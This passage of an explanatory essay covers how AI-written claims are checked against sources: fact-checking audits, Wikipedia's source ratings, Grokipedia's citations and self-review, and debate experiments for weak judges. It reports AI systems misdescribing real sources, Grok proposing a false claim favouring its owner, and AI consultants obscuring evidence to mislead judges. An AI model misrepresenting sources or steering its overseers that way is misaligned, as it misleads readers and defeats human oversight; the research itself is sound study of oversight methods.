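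### Sentences that draw on several sources

Suppose the same report continues with "Shorter shifts prevent more medication errors than electronic prescribing does." It cites the article on nurses, which reports a 20% reduction in errors, and another article that reports a 15% reduction from electronic prescribing. Neither research team compared the two measures. A checker who reads each article separately will find no support for the claim, and one who only compares the percentages may miss that the two trials counted errors differently. The checker has to read both teams' methods and decide whether the comparison is fair. Even if it is, the sentence would fail under Wikipedia's policy, because editors may not combine sources to reach a new conclusion.

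Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a post about DeepFact, explains that a sentence in an AI research agent's report may depend on the rest of the report for its meaning. Most checking tools, however, were built to match a claim with a short quotation or a single document.

Huang and colleagues, some of them at Amazon, tested whether experts could check claims in AI-written reports. They recruited PhD-level specialists, had AI agents write reports on research questions the specialists had proposed, and let each specialist pick the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims the specialists checked were hidden tests with known answers. One in five of these was a supported claim. The researchers had made the others by inserting an error into a genuine sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier.

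The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden tests right. If accuracy here means telling supported claims from unsupported ones, rejecting every test claim would have scored 80%. On that reading, the specialists accepted at least 24% of the claims with inserted errors, and more if they got any of the supported ones right.

Huang and colleagues then gave the specialists a different task. An AI agent checked the same claims, and where it disagreed with the recorded label, it had to submit evidence and a written argument. The specialist compared this with the existing argument and kept the stronger one. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden tests had risen to 90.9%. Amazon attributes the gain to the fact that comparing two concrete cases is easier than judging a claim from scratch. That seems plausible, but the agents also became more capable from round to round, so the format can't explain the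 whole gain. The process also differs from a debate because the agents were trying to reach the right answer rather than to win.

The project also produced an automatic checker, DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, summarises them and asks follow-up questions about details that the summaries left out. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or uses up its budget. According to Amazon, DeepFact-Eval reached 83.4% accuracy on the project's benchmark, compared with 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checking system and 69.1% for an earlier research agent. Agents acting as challengers helped revise the benchmark's labels, so the benchmark may favour checkers that work in a similar way.

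Huang and colleagues' DeepFact-Eval checks whether the wider literature supports a claim, not just the sources that the report cites. This is closer to judging truth directly, so we can't infer from its accuracy how well a machine would judge claims by the cited sources alone.

### How often deployed systems pass

An early audit of AI search, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), supplied one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. In a more recent audit, Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending searches into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. A language model extracted the claims and compared 98,020 of them with the pages the overviews cited.

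| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page covers the claim | 6,840 | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the first two labels as consistent with the sources, which gives a pass rate of 89.0%. In one failure, an overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

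Two annotators independently relabelled 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). After settling their differences, they agreed with the model on 98 of the 100. The model's two errors, one "clear" verdict and one "vague", were both too generous. Twenty verdicts per label is a small sample, but if 5% of all the "clear" verdicts were wrong, as in this sample, that would be about 4,100 claims. If many of those had no support, the 11.0% failure rate would be noticeably too low.

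The failure rate may also be too high. Xu and colleagues didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, so they couldn't detect support there. Of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 59.9% came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If all those claims had support on the missing pages, the failure rate would fall to 5.3%. Some cited pages had also changed by the time the researchers read them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, compared with 95% in health. The climate figure was low mainly because the overviews gave live weather figures and the forecasts had since been updated.

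Even when most claims pass, many answers contain at least one that fails. Only 41.9% of the overviews had no failed claims. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of passing, an overview with 13 claims, roughly the average, would have no failures 22% of the time. The actual share is higher partly because some overviews are short and partly because failures cluster. In 205 overviews, more than half of the claims failed.

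Webb's study of the same product, which used factual benchmark questions, found support for about 67% of claims. A pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing the procedure that produced it. The two studies used different questions, checking models and methods of extracting claims, so their results don't show whether Google's summaries improved or got worse.

Newer models don't reliably do better. Hobbs and Hinson report figures from the software company Vectara, which measures how often models add unsupported material when summarising a document. In October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

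Wilde and colleagues checked the claims in chatbots' answers to news questions against evidence from the web, regardless of what the chatbots had cited. In May 2026, the share of false claims ranged from 0.85% for ChatGPT to 4.3% for Claude. Because answers contained 11 to 19 claims on average, 8.9% of ChatGPT's answers and 41.1% of Claude's included at least one false claim. Claude nevertheless scored highest for source quality.

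The experts in that study agreed only moderately on whether claims were true, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39. This was well below the agreement Rashkin and colleagues' annotators reached on whether sources supported claims. The two studies used different people and material, but the gap is in the direction Nakano and colleagues predicted. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to read a claim, for example whether the evidence justified the phrase "most states". People judging support have to deal with such wording too.

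Even careful people misdescribe sources too. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, checked 15 quantitative claims in the first draft of a set of criteria for AI evaluators. Each claim had to match a word-for-word quotation with a stated location in its source. Five failed. The source contradicted one, and the other four overstated the evidence, which a reader can easily miss when the source is real and on the right subject. Gozel had read the papers and was under no deadline pressure. With only 15 claims from one author, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 62%.

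### Finding weak citations on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has far more citations than its volunteers can reread, so even a tool that only helped them choose which to check first could be useful. In *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2023), Petroni and colleagues introduced SIDE, a system that flags citations unlikely to support their claims and searches the web for better ones. They trained it on the references in Featured Articles, which editors consider Wikipedia's best. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*, people preferred SIDE's suggestion to the original reference 70% of the time for the 10% of citations it rated least likely to support their claims.

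That result supports using SIDE to decide which citations to check first. It doesn't mean that 70% of those citations were wrong, because an editor can prefer a better source to an adequate one. It also doesn't show how many bad citations SIDE rated as sound. Under SIDE's design, a person still makes the final choice, so a mistaken flag wastes some time but doesn't remove a good reference.

AI-written text has since added to the work of checking citations. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group founded in 2023, looks for such text and repairs or removes it. Its co-founder Ellia Lebleu told the magazine IEEE Spectrum in October 2026 that AI tools often find a real source and then misdescribe its contents. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the interview, adds an example from the project's page. An AI-written passage in the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*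 cited German and French sources that existed but were off topic, so checking only that they existed would not have caught the problem. The French one was about a different creature.

The volunteers start with sentences that look suspicious, compare them with their citations, and then check the same editor's other recent additions. One of them has built an AI tool that screens for mismatches between claims and sources, although Lebleu acknowledges that it makes mistakes too. Wikipedia's rules let administrators quickly delete a page that shows clear signs of machine generation, including references that don't exist. A single bad citation isn't enough, and administrators must first rule out dead links and typing errors.

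Editors' impressions of AI citations are much worse than the 89% pass rate for Google's overviews suggests. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), the longtime editor Sage Ross says that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that they usually fail badly when they have to show which source backs which fact. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, reports that he has always found a verifiability problem in student text that a detector flagged as AI-generated.

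Part of the difference may come from how the text was written. Google's system retrieves pages and writes from them, while a chatbot user can ask for an article first and references afterwards. Another part is length. If each claim independently had the same 89% chance of passing, a text with 30 claims would have no failures only about 3% of the time. Wunsch could therefore find a fault in nearly every text even if most of the citations were sound.

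## Deciding which sources count

A checker can read every citation correctly and still pass a false claim, because the source may be wrong. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its original entry on the researcher Renée DiResta claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 US election, and cited the commentator Mike Benz. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta calls the claim a fabrication. If the claim appears in Benz's work, a checker who judges only whether the source supports it must rule "supported" unless the rules exclude Benz. The dispute is then about whether Benz is an admissible source, meaning one the protocol accepts as evidence.

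Judging sources instead of individual claims is practical because one decision about a source covers every claim that cites it, and people can make that decision before they know whose side it will help. But a rating describes only a source's average reliability. An outlet that is right 99% of the time still prints 1,000 false statements in every 100,000, and an advocate may need only one of them to support a false claim.

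A stricter list gives the advocate fewer errors to choose from, but it also excludes support for some true claims. Suppose a broad list contains a source for 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones, while a narrow list contains a source for 70% of true claims and 10% of false ones. For a judge who never misreads, switching to the narrow list raises the likelihood ratio from about 2.4 to 7, but it also raises the share of true claims rejected from 5% to 30%.

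### Wikipedia's perennial sources list

Since 2018, editors of the English Wikipedia have kept a list of sources whose reliability they argue about often. It has five main ratings.

| Rating | How editors may use the source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Cite it in its areas of expertise | The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Al Jazeera |
| Marginally reliable | Decide case by case | National Review, Salon, China Daily |
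| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person | The Federalist, Daily Kos, Amazon user reviews |
| Deprecated | Avoid it almost entirely, except for uncontroversial statements about itself | Daily Mail, Occupy Democrats, RT, Grokipedia |
| Blacklisted | The software refuses links to it | Natural News, The Points Guy |

According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, blacklisting is a separate mechanism from grading a source's reliability, and editors use it mostly against spam. Editors can still save a citation to a deprecated source unless the source is also on the blacklist.

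Editors usually discuss a source on a public noticeboard. Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, in its 2022 wording, sets a low bar for adding a source to its list. Editors generally expect either two significant discussions or one uninterrupted "request for comment", a formal invitation to the community to give its views. A noticeboard discussion that names the source in its heading can count as significant if just two editors comment on the source's reliability. To deprecate a source, editors start with a request for comment. Someone then assesses the arguments and states what consensus they support. The discussion stays in a public archive.

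Far more editors discussed how to rate the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. In April 2024, they began debating whether the ADL was reliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, on antisemitism, and in its database of hate symbols. About 120 took part over two months. Some defended the ADL in every context, and others considered it unreliable in all of them. Critics objected that it had changed its method so that it counted pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. They also cited statements by its chief executive that its staff had criticised.

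The discussion closed in June with editors rating the ADL generally unreliable on the conflict, including where the conflict overlaps with antisemitism, but roughly reliable on antisemitism otherwise. They accepted the database as evidence that a symbol exists, but not for details such as its history. An administrator who assessed the consensus wrote that the ADL had damaged its reputation for accuracy by publishing misinformation about the conflict and not retracting it. The ADL called the downgrade part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, replied that it doesn't intervene in such ratings.

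The editors had to argue about truth to settle this. To call the ADL unreliable on the conflict, they had to decide that some of its statements were false or misleading, which meant taking a view on what counts as antisemitism. But editors of many articles could then reuse their answer.

Other ratings depend on date as well as subject. Editors consider CNET, a technology website, reliable for articles published before October 2020, but generally unreliable for those published from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written with AI. An AI protocol could copy this by storing a rating for each combination of source, subject and period.

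The ratings change what people cite. Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that after editors deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median lifespan of citations to it fell by more than two thirds. But the list covers only 880 domains, and its "generally reliable" and "generally unreliable" ratings together apply to about 16% of Wikipedia's citations. For most of the rest, editors have to apply the general guideline on reliable sources themselves.

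### Raters, search engines and a single operator

In the WebGPT project, Nakano and colleagues asked each labeler to rate the trustworthiness of every reference an answer relied on, and then to mark how well each claim was supported. For most of the project, however, labelers had to complete all these steps in only a tenth of the comparisons. In the rest, they had to give only their final preference between the two answers, and this preference was the only rating the researchers used in training.

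A labeler's opinion of a source could affect the reward only through their overall impression of the answer. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, so their ideas of a trustworthy website probably had a large influence. The method is flexible, because a labeler can accept a company's website as a source on its opening hours but reject it on the safety of its products. But it produces no public list of accepted sources that people could inspect or challenge. The trained network also scores answers that cite sources no labeler rated.

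A search engine narrowed the choice of sources before labelers saw any references. WebGPT sent its queries to Microsoft's Bing, and the researchers removed results from Reddit and Quora so that the model couldn't copy answers from those sites. A search engine can rank pages on almost any subject without a community having to debate them. But the ranking depends on more than relevance, its operator can change it without notice, and publishers work hard to appear near the top. It also depends on how the query is worded, as Dunn's search for "precognition" suggested.

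AI systems that search the web cite sources that Wikipedia's editors reject. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, report an analysis by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI products by March 2026, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million citations.

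A single company, xAI, controls the choice of sources for Grokipedia. It launched the site in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and Musk presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. xAI hasn't disclosed how the system works. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a published article that contained traces of Grok's calls to outside tools, which suggests that Grok retrieves documents as it writes.

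Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change. Grok then approves or rejects the change, which typically took about three minutes in the first months. According to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, Grok came to make more than three quarters of the suggestions itself. It accepted two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of people's.

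Grok gives written reasons for its decisions, and some of them resemble a Wikipedia editor's. It rejected its own suggestion to mention a congresswoman's refusal of a television interview because this would favour "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance". *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) quotes Grok's assessment of a request to remove a fabricated passage about Savage, a case that recalls Jaron Lanier's attempts to correct his Wikipedia entry. Grok trusted a post on Savage's website denying the events, because "it originates from the subject of the article", and also found that the timeline in the passage didn't fit. The correction was right, but someone who wanted to remove an embarrassing truth could also publish a denial.

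A single operator can also have a stake in the result. CJR reports that Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that government files on Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him, one day after the release of those files, which mentioned him several times.

Grok stopped reviewing suggested edits around 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions from the following three months, with 13,002 suggestions still waiting. Before the halt, Grok had approved 76.5% of factual edits. The log was also unreliable after a mass rewrite in March, showing some accepted edits as rejected even though the articles still contained the changes. On Wikipedia, a reader who disagrees with a source can at least find out who added it and argue with them.

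### What Grokipedia cites

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares nearly all of Grokipedia's articles, collected within days of its launch, with Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
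| Articles that cite at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to domains with an outside quality score of at least 0.6 out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first four rows use Wikipedia's own ratings, which favors Wikipedia because its editors replace sources they have rated badly and its software blocks links to blacklisted ones. The fourth row also exaggerates the difference, because Grokipedia's articles had about twice as many citations and so more chances to include a bad one. But the last row uses scores from outside Wikipedia, which researchers combined from several expert ratings of news sites, and it shows a difference in the same direction. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations. Triedman is also a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise.

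Grokipedia had adapted 56% of its articles from Wikipedia under a licence notice. The remaining articles differed more from their Wikipedia counterparts, and 11.7% of them cited a blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the counterparts.

More recently, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) compared Wikipedia and Grokipedia using 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles collected in September 2026. An AI model sorted nearly 600,000 citations into eight types of source. Journalism made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's, while scholarly work made up about 27% and 10% respectively. The share of user-generated content, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia. In nearly half of the pairs, however, the two articles had a very similar mix of source types.

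Triedman and Mantzarlis seem to have found the opposite for scholarship. Academic websites made up 19 of Grokipedia's hundred most-cited domains and only two of Wikipedia's. However, they counted websites, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited work. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and many of these books are scholarly, but a count of academic websites misses them. The two studies also covered different articles and dates, but a protocol meant to favour scholarship would do better to classify the work than the website.

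Classifying works is harder, though. A second AI model agreed with the first on 82% of a sample of citations. Two people then coded some of the citations the models disagreed on, and they agreed with each other only 30% of the time. These citations were often borderline, such as articles that could be classed as either news or opinion.

Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared the political lean of the sources cited in 17,790 pairs of articles. Where Grokipedia's text differed most from Wikipedia's, its sources were further to the right, mainly in articles on politics, history and religion. Yasseri and Mohammadi scored websites rather than individual articles, using a scale based on US politics.

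Grokipedia and Wikipedia differ in wording as well as in sources. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four AI models rate the neutrality of both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral on average. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a classifier to estimate whether each sentence's author supported conservatives or liberals. The classifier's scores were higher for politicians with more conservative voting records, and they rose about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos detected no extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money, which is some evidence against simple favouritism by Grokipedia's owner. The classifier can't always distinguish sentences that take a side from sentences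 that describe one, and neither study isolates the effect of the sources.

### Political lean and reliability

Wikipedia's sources have a lean of their own. Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, started from 29.3 million citations in the English Wikipedia of May 2020. They scored the outlets with an index based on the politics of each outlet's audience on Facebook:

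score = −2 × P(very liberal) − P(liberal) + P(conservative) + 2 × P(very conservative)

Each P is the share of the audience in that group, and moderates count as zero. For example, an audience that is 20% very liberal, 35% liberal, 25% moderate, 16% conservative and 4% very conservative has a score of −0.51. The average over the 4.9 million citations for which the researchers could find a score was also −0.51. The lean to the left appeared in all the main subject areas.

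Yang and Colavizza tested whether reliability explains the lean, as it would if editors preferred reliable outlets and those outlets happened to have liberal audiences. Using factual ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, they found no clear pattern. Compared with outlets rated "mostly factual", those rated "high" scored 0.09 further left, those rated "very high" scored 0.16 further right, and those rated "mixed" scored 0.20 further left. The whole model, which also included the articles' subjects, explained less than 5% of the variation in lean.

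These figures don't show how far Wikipedia's articles lean politically. An outlet with a liberal audience can report a football result neutrally, and zero on the scale isn't necessarily the political centre of the country. The reliability ratings are also disputable, since Media Bias/Fact Check rated The Guardian "mixed" while Wikipedia's editors rate it generally reliable. The data cover one month in 2020, so they can't show whether the perennial sources list caused the lean.

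Critics on the American right argue that the list is politically biased. In 2019, editors deprecated several outlets that supported Donald Trump, including The Epoch Times and The Daily Caller. In 2025, the Media Research Center, a conservative group, said the list worked as a blacklist against conservative media. If editors exclude one side's outlets, an article can represent its admissible sources faithfully and still favour the other side.

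The slant could also reinforce itself. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argued in 2023 that rating sources had made Wikipedia more hostile to pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and had given it a reputation for leaning liberal on US politics. Some editors more sympathetic to fringe or conservative views became discontented and left, and those who remained decided the later ratings.

Defenders reply that reliability and political balance are different. Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, reports that when Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales was asked about bias, he said that a peer-reviewed medical paper carries more weight than a tabloid's claim. Editors decided in 2010 that Fox News was politically biased but generally reliable. In 2020 they downgraded it only for science and politics, citing its pandemic coverage and false reports of "no-go zones" in British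 cities. They have also deprecated left-wing outlets such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone, and they rate The Wall Street Journal and The Daily Telegraph, both popular with conservatives, as generally reliable.

The distinction is sound, but people can apply it unevenly, for example by searching harder for errors in outlets they dislike. Counting the banned outlets on each side can't show whether this has happened, because one side may have more unreliable outlets. A better test would draw stories at random from many outlets, remove the outlets' names, and have people of different politics check the stories for errors. If conservative outlets had worse ratings than liberal ones with the same error rate, the critics would be right. Such a test would take too much work for most volunteers, but a developer building a list for an AI protocol could pay for it.

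### Circular sources and bulk publishing

Two sources can both have good ratings without being independent. In circular sourcing, someone adds an unsourced statement to Wikipedia, a publication copies it, and an editor later cites the publication for it. That editor may follow the rules exactly, and the statement now looks verified, although the only evidence for it is the original edit.

Copying also undermines rules that require several sources. Suppose two sources are each wrong about a certain kind of fact 10% of the time. Both will be wrong only 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if one copied the other.

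Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station, in India, copied Wikipedia's text word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996", without a notice crediting Wikipedia. Only about one in 100,000 citations across Grokipedia led to Wikipedia or its sister projects. A judge who found the same statement in both encyclopedias could easily count one source as two independent ones.

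In another case of circular sourcing, a sentence in Grokipedia's article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cited a public conversation in which someone had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's answer contained the claim, along with a warning that some of its material was speculative. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 1,050 citations to such conversations, a tiny share of the total.

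A protocol can exclude chatbot conversations by their web address. To detect copied text, a checker can compare dates. Wikipedia's public edit history records when a statement first appeared, and if the statement is older than the article cited to support it, the article may have copied it from Wikipedia. This check is much harder on Grokipedia because its log is unreliable.

Publishers can also distort the pool of sources by mass-producing pages. An AI system that searches the web is more likely to find a claim that appears on many pages, and publishers can now generate those pages cheaply. They only need some of the pages to reach the AI systems people use, and don't have to persuade any reader directly. Thomas Germain got his invented hot dog championship into Google's answers with just one blog post.

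Wikipedia has dealt with organised networks of such sites. In 2022, an EU task force on disinformation reported that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese Wikipedias were citing pro-Russian disinformation websites that the English Wikipedia had blacklisted. Each language edition decides for itself which sources to allow, so a ban in one doesn't apply to the others. An AI system that reads all these languages needs source rules that cover them all.

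Grokipedia illustrates how far machine-written text can spread, whatever its purpose. It had more than six million articles by August 2026, and 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI products date from roughly its first five months. Some of those products' answers may in turn become sources for other pages.

How well a protocol resists bulk publishing depends heavily on how it treats sources that nobody has rated. Articles on the English Wikipedia cited about 1.55 million different domains in 2020, compared with the 880 on the perennial sources list. If the protocol admits every source that isn't banned, a publisher can register new websites faster than anyone can ban them. If it admits only approved sources, it excludes those new websites, but it also excludes any unapproved local newspaper or specialist journal that is the only source for a true claim.

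## Debate in which the judge can check quotes and sources

A list of admissible sources limits what an advocate can cite, but the advocate still chooses which words to quote and what to argue from them. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to look for faults in those choices. Some researchers have also given the judge a simple tool that checks whether quoted words appear in the source.

### What a verified quote establishes

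A verified quote is a quotation that a program or an official has confirmed appears word for word in the source. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built this check into debates about stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. It has four steps:

1. A debater writes an argument and puts tags around any words it presents as a quotation from the story.
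2. A program searches the story for exactly those words.
3. The program labels the quotation as verified if it finds the words, and as unverified if it doesn't. An unverified quotation stays in the argument.
4. The judge reads the argument with the labels, under an instruction to trust only verified quotes.

The judge therefore doesn't have to take either debater's word for what the story contains. But the program checks only whether the quoted text appears in the story, not what it means there. Suppose the question is why a captain turned her ship around, and the story contains the sentence "Ruiz told the crew that the engine had failed, although it was running perfectly." The debater who has to defend the answer "because of an engine failure" quotes "the engine had failed". The program finds those four words and correctly labels them as verified, but the full sentence contradicts the answer.

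The opponent can defeat this argument by quoting the rest of the sentence, which the program will also verify, but a consultancy has no opponent to do this. A verified quote can also come from a character who is lying, describe a situation that changes later in the story, or have nothing to do with the question. The program confirms only that the quoted words appear in the text. The judge still has to decide whether they support the answer, usually from a few fragments that the debaters selected. GopherCite's quotations also matched their pages word for word, and raters still accepted many false answers.

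### Debates about stories the judge couldn't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters as stand-ins for future AI systems that argue well. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. They debated questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. People who had only 45 seconds to read the story mostly got these questions wrong, while people with unlimited time got them right. The researchers also left out questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle, so that a single quote would rarely win the debate.

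In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of a typical story per round. The judge saw the quotes highlighted in yellow and also listed in story order in a separate panel.

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

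score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Giving the correct answer 90% costs 0.15 points, giving it 10% costs 3.32, and each further round costs 0.05. Judges therefore did best by reporting their real uncertainty and stopping when another round was unlikely to help.

Judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the judges' mistakes in debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 33% the judge had ended the debate too early. In consultancy, 52% of mistakes came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues inferred that more skilled advocates would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. But the researchers found no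 difference between the two protocols when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Khan and colleagues did find a difference with AI debaters. They used a later version, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. AI judges did so 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the right answer than when they defended the wrong one. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate.

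An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, about 17 percentage points more than AI judges that relied on two advocates and verified quotes.

Debate's advantage has been clearest where the judge lacked the text. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker AI models judge debates between stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. It also beat a judge answering alone on the reading questions where only the debaters had the text, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal review these experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and point out that the advantage on QuALITY also shrinks when the judge can see the passage. They suggest that part of the benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge rather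 than helping the judge evaluate it.

This matters for source-grounded adjudication because the judge can normally open the source. If the source is one short passage, an opposing debater may add little. But a judge can't read every page of the sources for a report with 200 citations, and so would be in much the same position as the QuALITY judges, with debaters who know where to look.

Both experiments on QuALITY scored judges on whether they chose the correct answer. Since the stories are fiction, the source can't be wrong, and the correct answer is the one that the whole story supports. The experiments therefore test whether a judge can avoid misreading fragments of a source, but they can't show what happens when an advocate finds a real source that supports a false claim.

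### References on contested claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which sources conflict and judges already have opinions. The study used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true, and the judge could question either of them.

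The researchers gave the debaters web pages to cite, with factual pages for the true side and misinformation for the false side. The factual pages were easy to find, but finding misinformation often required targeted searches of unreliable websites. GPT-4o then expanded the search engine's snippets to give the debaters more material, so a model had already processed some of what they cited.

The judges couldn't open any of these sources. They could see that a debater claimed to have evidence, but they couldn't check whether the cited page contained it. These citations were therefore a weaker safeguard than the verified quotes in the story debates.

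Rahman and colleagues selected 68 judges from 650 people in the United States. Half had mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, and half were sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges said whether each claim was true before and after hearing the arguments.

| Judges | Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
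| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, reports that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Most of the difference between these two figures comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The 4.7-point advantage for sceptics wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither was the difference between the two groups (p = 0.13), so the experiment gives little reason to think that debate works better for people with one set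 of beliefs than the other.

The final version also has human judges assess claims about climate change, and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The advantage was 10 points for COVID-19, so it was presumably about 4 for climate change.

The order of the sessions and the selection of judges may account for some of the COVID-19 result. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were probably more careful on average. They didn't start out knowing much more, since they were right 63.2% of the time before the arguments, compared with 61.4% in the consultancies. But careful people may learn more from any set of arguments.

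As a judge without further instructions, GPT-4o was about as accurate as people (69.8%). Accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave each AI judge a participant's demographic profile and COVID-19 beliefs and shared this information with the debaters. It isn't obvious why imitating a person, including a sceptic, should make a model more accurate than both the people and the model without a profile.

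Rahman and colleagues scored truth, using the experts' labels. If they had instead let the judges open the sources and asked whether the sources supported the claims, the judges could often have found that both debaters had cited their pages faithfully, because the researchers had found pages for both sides. The verdict would then have depended on which sources were allowed. A judge limited to the scientific papers behind the labels would have agreed with the labels whenever they read the papers correctly, while a judge who had to accept any page on the web would have been left with a draw.

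### Checking a critic's point or taking its word

An opponent's objection helps a judge most when the judge can check it. Elasky and colleagues studied this on tasks where nothing is hidden. A strong model, the proposer, answered a problem, and a critic of the same strength decided whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems, scored by running tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

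The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. This is fairer than ordinary consultancy because the proposer never has to defend an answer it would reject.

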